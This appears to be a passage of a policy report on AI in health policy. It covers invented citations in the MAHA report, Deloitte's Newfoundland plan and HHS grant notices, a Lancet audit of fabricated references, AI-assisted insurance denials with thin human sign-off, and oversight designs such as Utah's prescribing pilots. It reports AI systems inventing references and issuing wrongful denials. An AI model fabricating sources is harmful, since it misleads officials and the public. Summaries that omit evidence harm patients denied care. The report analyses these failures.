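The report also misused real research. Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (2025) quotes Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, who denied writing one of the cited papers. Farber also objected to the commission's use of research on the overprescribing of asthma drugs. The commission had generalised to the whole country in 2025 from data on one Texas Medicaid plan between 2011 and 2015.

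The White House called the errors "formatting issues" and promised to fix them, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*. Bad formatting cannot explain why the MAHA report listed Keyes as the author of a paper she never wrote, though it can make a real paper hard to find.

### Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

In March 2023, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador hired the consulting firm Deloitte to plan its health workforce. The contract was worth 1.1 million Canadian dollars, but the province paid nearly 1.6 million. Its health department published the first phase of the plan on 29 May 2025, the same day NOTUS published its findings about the MAHA report. The plan projected staffing needs in 21 occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland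 and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025).

Later that year, the local news outlet The Independent found at least four citations to papers that don't exist, as it reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. One supposedly weighed the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province instead of overseas, which would have been useful to a province short of nurses. CTV News' *N.L. government pledges strict review on AI use* gives its title as "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada".

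Both Deloitte and the department could have checked the references before publication. VOCM, a local broadcaster, reported that Deloitte later acknowledged the incorrect citations and agreed to review all of them and report back to the government. Deloitte accepted full responsibility for the quality of its work but stood by its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The government promised a strict review of how it uses AI. Journalists had recently found false citations in the government's education plan too.

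Deloitte's recommendations could be right, since they may rest on staffing data, interviews or other studies. But if a recommendation stays the same after its source turns out not to exist, it was never based on that source. The province would learn more by asking what evidence supports each affected recommendation than by asking for a corrected list of references.

### The rules for teen pregnancy prevention grants

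The third case went to court, so the public record is much fuller. Congress has funded programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy since 2010 and provided $101 million for 2026. Three-quarters of the money left after administrative costs must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. The rest is for developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026, HHS published two notices that invited applications under new rules. Programmes would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later, it began cancelling existing grants because they did not fit its priorities. It cancelled 53 of 67 grants two years before they were due to end, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Two counties, a branch of Planned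 Parenthood and the sex education group SIECUS sued in July.

The notices cited seven articles, and Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, tried to find them. Two appeared to be completely made up. Three others were not in the journals HHS named, although the listed authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere.

According to the plaintiffs' brief (Public Citizen, 2026), those real articles would not have helped HHS much. HHS cited one source on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the nearest real article measured sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. HHS cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviewed how well family planning works when couples track fertility.

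The plaintiffs inferred that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices. In HHS's *Defendants’ Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government argued that its new priorities were reasonable and that the emergency timetable left no time for a full discussion. Its defence of the policy did not address the citations.

Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Hennepin County v. HHS* on 19 August. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) repeats Talmor's count and calls such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Cooper was describing what the errors looked like, and did not find that HHS had used AI.

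The citations were also a small part of the case, and the result would probably have been the same if all seven references had been correct. American agencies must by law give reasons for their decisions, and Cooper thought HHS had probably failed in several ways: its terms were too vague for applicants to follow, it had not dealt with evidence that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective, and it had barely acknowledged that it was changing course. On the first point, HHS itself wrote that standards for teaching body literacy were almost entirely absent.

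Cooper granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred HHS from carrying out the new policy, including through the two notices, but HHS could still invite applications under the earlier rules.

The injunction did not restore the cancelled grants, worth nearly $70 million. Cooper was not sure whether the grants counted as contracts, and the Court of Federal Claims hears contract claims against the government. The order also did not settle who would win, because Cooper had ruled quickly and without the full administrative record. HealthDay (2026) reported that the ruling might block funding cuts for now, but organisations that had already lost their grants still did not have the money.

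In late September, with less than a week left in the financial year, HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). Cooper had not yet decided whether to reinstate the grants. Bridgercare, a Montana nonprofit that had lost its grant, expected to lay off staff who taught in 21 counties.

### Invented references in medical journals

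Health officials also rely on journal articles, some of which contain invented references too. In May 2026, The Lancet published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who built a program to check references on a large scale.

The program scanned about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive, that were published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. It extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the main index of medical research. It did not check the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The program looked for the references in PubMed and three other databases, and used AI to distinguish invented papers from real ones cited with small formatting differences, such as a shortened title.

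An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000, ThePrint reports. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

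The real numbers are probably higher. As Practical Neurology points out, the researchers estimated how many flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones the program missed. They may have missed many more by including only references with a PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so an invented reference could enter the sample only if it carried a number that belonged to something else.

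Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause either. They mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. AI seems the most likely explanation for such a steep rise. But their audit begins a month after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show how common these references were before chatbots.

### How an invented study could reach a guideline

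Topaz and colleagues found a higher rate of fabricated references in review articles than in other papers. This matters for policy because guideline writers often use reviews to avoid reading every study themselves.

A careful systematic review has some protection against invented studies, because extracting the data requires the full text of each study, and an invented study has none. An invented study is more likely to go unnoticed in a narrative review, which discusses the literature without extracting data from each paper, or in the background section of a guideline.

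Suppose a narrative review states that evening clinics double vaccination rates among people over 65, and cites an invented trial. A health ministry's language model, drafting a flu guideline, repeats the claim and cites the review. An analyst confirms that the review exists and contains the claim. Every source in the ministry's reference list is genuine, but the claim still has no evidence behind it. If the ministry publishes the guideline, other health bodies can cite it instead of the review, and their readers will have to check one more document before they reach the invented trial.

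The risk for a single document is modest but no longer negligible. If the ministry's summary cited thirty papers from early 2026, and each had a 1 in 277 chance of containing a fabricated reference, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. For thirty papers from 2023, it would be about 1%. Most of the fabricated references would probably support minor points that the ministry never uses. However, the journals are doing little to remove them. When Topaz spoke to ThePrint, 98.4% of the papers that the audit flagged remained uncorrected.

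### What looking up a reference can't catch

Invented references are the easiest of these errors for a machine to catch, because public databases can usually show whether a paper exists without relying on the model that wrote the text. A program can search for the title, then compare the authors, journal and year. For the HHS notices, this check should have flagged five of the seven articles within seconds.

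Some alarms would be false, because databases of journal articles don't include every government report and web pages move. The MAHA report had at least 21 dead links, some of which may once have led to real documents. A person would have to check the flagged citations, but that is much less work than checking all 522 footnotes.

If HHS had used a program to check that its references existed before publishing the notices, staff would have deleted the two invented references and replaced the other three with the real articles they resembled. The remaining references would all have passed the check, including the study of adults that HHS had cited for a claim about adolescents. The notices would have looked more reliable, but their claims would have been no better supported.

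Somebody has to read the article and compare it with the claim to catch that mistake. A language model can help, and might well have detected that the participants were adults. The Texas asthma research is harder to check because the study could be accurate and relevant while the conclusion drawn from it went too far. A reviewer has to judge whether doctors across the country now prescribe the way doctors in one Medicaid plan did more than ten years ago.

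A policy may not follow from the evidence even when every study is read correctly. Cooper accepted that abstinence teaching might suit some age groups or communities, but good evidence for that would not have explained why HHS wanted to require it in every programme.

Automatic reference checks should therefore become routine, but they will also remove a useful warning. An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody read the source, which gives readers a reason to distrust the rest of the document. Once software removes these references, careless reports will be harder to recognize.

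### What the three cases can't show

These cases don't show how often human review works. When a reviewer deletes an invented study from a draft, there is usually no public record. The failures that become public are also unrepresentative. NOTUS examined a prominent and controversial report, and Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit, but few people have a reason to spend five days checking the footnotes of an uncontroversial guideline.

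The cases don't show whether anyone reviewed the references. Kennedy led the commission, the Newfoundland health department published Deloitte's plan, and HHS issued the grant notices, but officials can approve a document without checking its sources. The MAHA report would have been published with the same seven invented references if a reviewer had removed 63 of 70 from the draft, or if the draft had contained only seven and nobody had checked them.

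If reviewers looked and missed the errors, they may need better tools or more time, but if nobody looked, the health body first has to assign someone to check. To find out which is more common, researchers would need the drafts and a record of what reviewers changed for a representative sample of documents, including those that caused no scandal.

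## Human sign-off in coverage and eligibility decisions

When an American insurer refuses to pay for a treatment on medical grounds, a named clinician usually has to approve the refusal. Coverage decisions like these apply health policy to individual patients. Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that cover more than half of people on Medicare, made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). They refuse a little under 8% of requests, or roughly 4 million a year.

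In a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37% said they used AI for prior authorisation. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure but says there is little concrete evidence of how well the tools work.

### From rule to appeal

Suppose a woman with back pain needs a spinal injection, and the coverage rule requires four weeks of other treatment first. Her doctor sends the insurer a form and sixty pages of notes. Software compares the notes with the rule, and if they meet it, the insurer can approve the request without a person looking at it. If something seems to be missing, the request goes to a nurse or doctor, perhaps with a summary and a recommendation to refuse.

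If the reviewer denies coverage, the patient's doctor can send more records, ask to speak to the reviewer, or appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer reconsiders the case first, and an independent body reviews it if the insurer upholds the denial.

Suppose the woman has had six weeks of physiotherapy, but the only record is a scanned letter that the software couldn't read. The summary lists no earlier treatment, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will conclude there was none. Mello and colleagues call this kind of check a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-made summary or a recommended refusal, even if that takes longer.

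Most of these arrangements require a person to review refusals but not approvals. The reviewer can overturn the software's mistaken refusals, but nobody checks its mistaken approvals. That makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm, though an unnecessary operation can also injure someone.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The case concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long someone leaving hospital will need care in a nursing facility. The families allege that UnitedHealth relied on the program instead of doctors' judgement, and so stopped paying for care too early.

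naviHealth told Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps families and providers plan care. Ross and Herman later reported that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that insurers had insisted only people could issue final denials, but that employees may have been under pressure to follow the software. Both could be true. A doctor can sign every denial while a staff target largely determines which ones reach the doctor's desk.

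The court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them. The main remaining claim, breach of contract, rests on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case may help establish what a company commits to when it tells people that a doctor will make the decision.

An order of 9 March 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose a great deal about its reviewers. It must hand over:

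- documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- policies and training material for nursing facility claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it says it began using the program
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend what care patients get after hospital
- records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program

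UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines. The families can therefore look for pressure on the reviewers, but will find it much harder to test whether the predictions were any good. UnitedHealth objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the judge left that question for later. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota was still extending deadlines for expert evidence and had not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

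### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

The families' complaint also claims that patients won more than nine in ten appeals against these denials. That rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't establish that the program or the people who used it were wrong 90% of the time.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 90. Those 90 are known errors, but nobody has tested the 9,900 denials that patients did not appeal. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.9%, if all the untested denials were correct, to 99.9%, if all of them were wrong.

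Appealed denials are a poor guide to how often the other denials are wrong. Patients with a strong case and a persistent doctor are probably more likely to appeal, so the denials that aren't appealed may contain a smaller share of errors. But many people don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can, and their cases may be just as strong.

Real figures leave the error rate almost as uncertain. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of 10,000 such denials, insurers would reverse 1,710 and 8,200 would go unappealed, so the error rate could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. UnitedHealth received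 42% of the appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive. These were refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about ending their care, and the figures don't show which denials involved AI.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied to the inspector general that denials often reflect missing documents and other administrative problems, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. In one large Illinois practice, about 60% of the denials overturned on appeal had an administrative cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). KFF adds that an insurer may give in to keep a case away from the independent reviewer, because losing there would lower the plan's quality rating. Still,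 an insurer that reverses 99.7% of appealed denials has a serious problem with its first decisions, whatever the cause. KFF puts the average delay after a refusal of post-hospital care at five to six days.

A random sample gives a much better estimate of the error rate. For a 2022 report, the inspector general had experts review 250 prior authorisation denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers, and they judged 13% to be wrong, according to APTA (2022), the American physiotherapists' association. With a sample of that size, the true figure was probably between about 9% and 17%. At 13%, 10,000 denials would include 1,300 errors. That is far fewer than the 9,000 implied by a "90% error rate", but over fourteen times the 90 found through appeals in the example.

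To measure what the human reviewer contributed, an investigator would also need to know what the software recommended before anyone signed.

### Cigna's doctors and Tennessee's software

The best-known allegation of careless sign-off involves much simpler software. In *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the investigative newsroom ProPublica described a system called PXDX, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. When they didn't match, a doctor could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

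Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX is a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment, so no one loses care. The last point is fair, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. The first two suggest that the doctor was hardly needed. If checking a claim only means comparing two codes, a program can do it alone, and a doctor's signature makes it look as though someone considered the patient. If the patient's records might justify an unusual test, a doctor cannot review them properly in 1.2 seconds.

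According to Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR model to target waste*, a federal court in California has let key claims proceed against a national insurer over an algorithm that allegedly issued blanket denials. Reed Smith doesn't name the insurer, but it is probably Cigna, which patients sued in the same court in 2023. The court held that an insurer could breach its duty to members by using automation without adequate oversight, even if clinicians were involved.

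In Tennessee, by contrast, the software applied the rules incorrectly. In 2019, TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, began using a new eligibility system that Deloitte had built at a cost of more than $400 million. In August 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in a class action that TennCare had unlawfully denied or ended coverage for thousands of people. He wrote that getting coverage should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". The system had sometimes used the wrong household information and had failed to check every category under which a person might qualify.

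Suppose a disabled man earns too much to qualify as a parent but would qualify because of his disability. If the system never tests the disability category, his file will show a correct income and a correct refusal under the parent rules. A caseworker could check every number and still miss the mistake. TennCare could have found this kind of fault before the launch by running invented applicants through the system, including at least one for each category who qualified only under that category.

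### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model now tests it in six states for 13 kinds of service, including spinal injections and skin substitutes for wounds. The government has some reason to worry about overuse. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

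Six technology companies use AI to handle prior authorisation requests, and are supposed to answer within 72 hours. The software may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. They can also skip prior authorisation, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

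The companies earn money only from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases each payment on what Medicare normally spends on the service, then adjusts it for the quality of the company's work. The American Hospital Association puts the companies' share at 10% to 20% of the savings, according to HFMA, an association for health finance managers. At 15%, a company would earn about $300 for refusing a $2,000 procedure.

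CMS has several safeguards against unjustified refusals. It audits decisions, pays only once per patient for each service, and takes back the money if an appeal succeeds. The companies also bear the cost of handling resubmissions, and CMS can remove a company that performs badly. But a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records. A company whose payment fell by 10%, from $300 to $270 per refusal, could make up the loss on 100 refusals by refusing 12 more requests.

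The appeals safeguard has the same weakness as the nine-in-ten figure. A patient can appeal only after a claim is denied, so she must first have the procedure and risk having to pay for it. If she gives up instead, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong, and probably only an audit would find the error.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in the first half of 2026, after the model began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) quotes Neprash as saying they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Services outside the programme showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*,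 so WISeR very probably caused the fall, though some of the missing procedures may only have been delayed.

There were delays under WISeR, and delays are much easier to prove than wrong decisions. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days took 15 to 20, according to the Office of Sen. Cantwell, a critic of the programme. EFF found one request in CMS's records that had waited 83 days. It also found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) explains that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, not for its refusals.

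In Texas, the approval rate rose from 62% at first to 84% after human review, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), which cites a Washington Post analysis. If clinicians reversed 22 of every 38 refusals that the software proposed, they were not simply accepting its decisions, and the software was very unreliable. But accounts differ on what the 62% measures, and some of the increase may have come from doctors who sent in missing records. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

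### State laws that require a clinician

WISeR's rule that a clinician must review every refusal resembles a growing number of state laws. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, and Arizona's HB 2175 in mid-2026. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* calls Washington's SB 5395 perhaps the most comprehensive of the newer laws.

| Law | Who may refuse care as medically unnecessary | What the reviewer must do |
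|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
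| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | Evaluate the patient's history and circumstances and the provider's recommendation |

California's law specifies what the reviewer must consider, while Arizona's focuses more on how the reviewer reaches a decision. A doctor who rejected claims in batches without opening the files would break either law. But a doctor who spends two minutes on an AI summary that includes the patient's history and the provider's recommendation has arguably considered everything California requires. In Arizona, the question would be whether the doctor relied "solely" on the summary, which is difficult to prove because it depends on what the doctor was thinking.

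Neither law sets a minimum review time or makes insurers report how often reviewers overrule the software. California requires insurers to review their AI tools periodically for accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect them at any time, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). But those powers apply mainly to the tool, and a good audit of it would not show whether the doctor read the file.

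Maryland now collects quarterly reports of denials, and its commissioner can investigate a sharp increase, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Such reports could reveal a sudden rise in an insurer's denials, but not bad denials that its reviewers have approved at a steady rate for years. No state seems to have published figures on whether reviewers do what these laws require.

The state laws also don't apply to many patients. Most workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage follows federal rules, which already require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity. That requirement formally covered UnitedHealth's patients for at least part of the period in dispute.

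Regulators could check compliance using insurers' systems, which can record which documents a reviewer opened, for how long, and what the software had recommended. A very short time would prove that nobody read the file, but a reviewer could also leave a file open without reading it. Such records would also help a medical director whose workload made proper review impossible, and who might otherwise become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over. To find out whether the decisions were right, a regulator would still need independent clinicians to examine a random sample of denials, including those that no patient appealed.

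## Ways of combining model output with expert judgement

A health body can have clinicians sign refusals that software prepared, ask experts to answer before they see the model's output, send them only the doubtful cases, or have them check a sample afterwards. The choice determines which errors the experts have a chance to catch and how much time they spend.

### Approving a finished draft

In the most common arrangement, the model produces the whole output, and a reviewer reads, edits and approves it. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, distinguishes this from a system that acts unless someone vetoes it. If the person reviewing a health ministry's flu plan is on holiday, the plan waits if it needs approval but goes ahead if the reviewer can only veto it.

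Having a reviewer approve the model's output works best for errors that are visible beside the source, such as a miscopied number, and it did well in the data extraction trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. It is much less effective at catching omissions, and once the model makes few enough errors, the reviewer adds more than they remove. Reviewers also see the model's answer before forming their own. Van Rooy warns that policymakers may favour the first option a system lists, even if the system leaves the choice to them.

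Checking takes longer as the amount of output grows. At just under 14 minutes per study, checking the data from the thirty studies in the flu summary would take about seven hours.

### Recording the expert's judgement first

To avoid anchoring on a model's answer, an expert can first write down their own answer and the reasons for it. For example, a virologist might predict that a vaccine will prevent 40% of admissions this winter because it is poorly matched to the circulating strain. If the virologist had seen the model's estimate of 60% first, they might have settled on 55%.

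The evidence for having experts answer before they see the model's output is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw it first. The physicians studied by Bentegeac and colleagues also answered first, and they almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one but often rejected a correct suggestion. Committing to an answer first seems to protect people from bad advice but also to make them reject good advice.

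Having an expert make an estimate independently of the model saves no time, because the expert does the whole task. A ministry should probably reserve this method for the few numbers that could change the decision. The record of both estimates is also useful afterwards, since it shows how often the expert and the model were each right when they differed.

### Working in parallel and settling disagreements

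In parallel work, the expert and the model do the same task separately. An arbitrator decides the cases where they differ, because an expert who has already committed to an answer may not be the best person to choose between it and the model's. Ideally, the arbitrator does not know which answer came from the model.

Suppose a screener and a model each misjudge 100 of 1,000 abstracts, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on about 180 abstracts and make the same mistake on about 10. If an arbitrator resolves 90% of the disagreements correctly, 18 of those errors remain, and the 10 shared mistakes bring the total to 28.

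If the screener and the model make half of their mistakes on the same 50 abstracts, they disagree on only 100. The arbitrator gets 10 of those wrong and never sees the 50 shared mistakes, so 60 errors remain. That is about twice as many errors as when they disagreed on 180 abstracts, though a manager might welcome the drop in disagreements. To find shared mistakes, someone has to check some of the abstracts on which the screener and the model agreed.

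Having a person and a model do the same task independently takes more human time than having a person approve the model's output, because the person does the full task and someone must then resolve any disagreements. Using two models and a human arbitrator takes less human time, but two models probably share more mistakes with each other than a model does with a person.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

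Routing, in which the model handles the cases it marks as certain and passes the rest to a person, saves more expert time. It works only if the model marks as uncertain the cases it would get wrong.

In a Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians also reviewed the recommended renewals, so the results show what they would have missed if they had reviewed only the cases the AI passed to them.

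Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend renewal for 720, and the physicians would want more information about roughly 65 of those. It would refer the other 280 to the physicians, who would consider about 87 of those referrals overcautious. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 65 but waste more of the physicians' time.

Most of the 65 disagreements were probably not dangerous. Doctronic's early analyses rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, the company did these analyses itself, and the physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they may not have noticed what it failed to ask.

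### Checking a random sample

When people no longer check every output, they can still audit some at random. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, an auditor who makes 300 checks has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one error. An auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Detecting rarer errors with the same confidence requires far larger samples.

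| Error rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor notices only 60% of them, 300 checks at an error rate of 1% give an 84% chance of finding at least one, and the auditor needs about 500 checks to get back to 95%.

Auditing a sample also leaves most errors in place. If 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors, checking 300 at random will find about three. Sampling is therefore better for detecting a problem than for correcting the errors, and it suits work where a single error does little harm or is easy to reverse.

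Checking a random sample of the abstracts a screening tool rejects is a poor way to find missed studies. If the tool rejects 3,000 abstracts and two of them are eligible, a random check of 300 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. A health ministry would learn more by testing the tool on studies already known to be eligible.

### Utah's oversight in stages

Utah first requires physicians to approve every request, then gradually reduces their role. Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after the prescription is sent, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system then works on its own and involves a clinician only when its rules require it.

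The state originally required only 250 reviews in total. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the number of drugs at 192, so the first stage could have ended after an average of little more than one prescription per drug. Requiring 250 reviews per group is much better. If physicians found no errors in 250 checks, they could be 95% confident that the group's error rate was below about 1.2%, though the rate for a rarely used drug in the group could still be much higher.

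Progress has been slow. Nonalgorithmic cites state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests between January and September. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached the second stage by September.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That reason was sound at the time, but it stops applying to a group of medicines once the AI can send renewals for them straight to the pharmacy. The state's answer also fits Ben Green's worry that a reviewer's presence makes a tool easier to defend.

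In October, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews, which should make the reviews more independent of the company.

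The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires a pilot to show at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" before it leaves the first stage. Hard stops are rules that block a prescription, for example if the patient is pregnant. The document also calls for hundreds of cases, but Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients.

A hundred patients are too few to measure how reliably the AI catches cases that need a hard stop. If ten of them should trigger one and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss up to about 26% of such patients. Nolla could get a better estimate by testing the system on several hundred invented patients, many of them pregnant or with severe acne.

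The 10% rule also gives weak protection when there are few prescriptions. If Nolla issued 200 a month, physicians would check 20. At an error rate of 1%, they would have an 18% chance of finding an error that month. A fixed minimum number of checks would avoid this problem.

Utah's best safeguard is that physicians go back to reviewing every prescription after a critical failure or a severe adverse event, which the company must report to the state within 24 hours. But this depends on someone noticing the failure, and with only 20 checks a month, the person who notices may well be a patient.

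### Pooling forecasts

An official can average two forecasts, but has to accept or reject a summary. To forecast hospital admissions, for example, each expert and each model gives a range, and the organiser combines the ranges. Everyone later learns how accurate the forecasts were.

The usual measure is the weighted interval score, which McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, define. It combines the scores of several ranges with the error of the middle estimate, and lower is better. For a single range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the score is

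(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × *d*

Here *d* is the distance by which the outcome misses the range, or zero if it falls inside. The score penalises wide ranges, and misses more heavily.

Suppose a ministry's flu planner gives an 80% range of 180 to 260 weekly admissions, the model gives 270 to 370, and the outcome is 280. Each forecast's score is the width of its range plus, with *α* at 0.2, 10 points for each admission by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The planner scores 80 + 200 = 280 and the model scores 100. Averaging the ends of the two ranges gives 225 to 315, which scores 90, better than either. If the model's range had been 200 to 260, it would have scored 260 and the average 270. Averaging helps most when the two forecasts err in opposite directions.

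From January to June 2021, McAndrew and colleagues collected people's monthly forecasts of US COVID-19 cases and deaths from two public forecasting sites and combined them with forecasts from computer models. According to the summary in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), people predicted cases about as well as the models and deaths less well, and combining the two sets improved the forecasts. But cases and deaths were falling then, so the result may not hold when an epidemic is growing or near its peak.

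Bosse and colleagues also ran a 13-week forecasting tournament in 2021. The crowd did about as well as the official European combination of models at predicting both cases and deaths, though the result depended on how they calculated the scores. The comparison was not completely independent, because the crowd's forecast was one of the nine or ten that typically went into the official combination, and participants could consult models before they answered.

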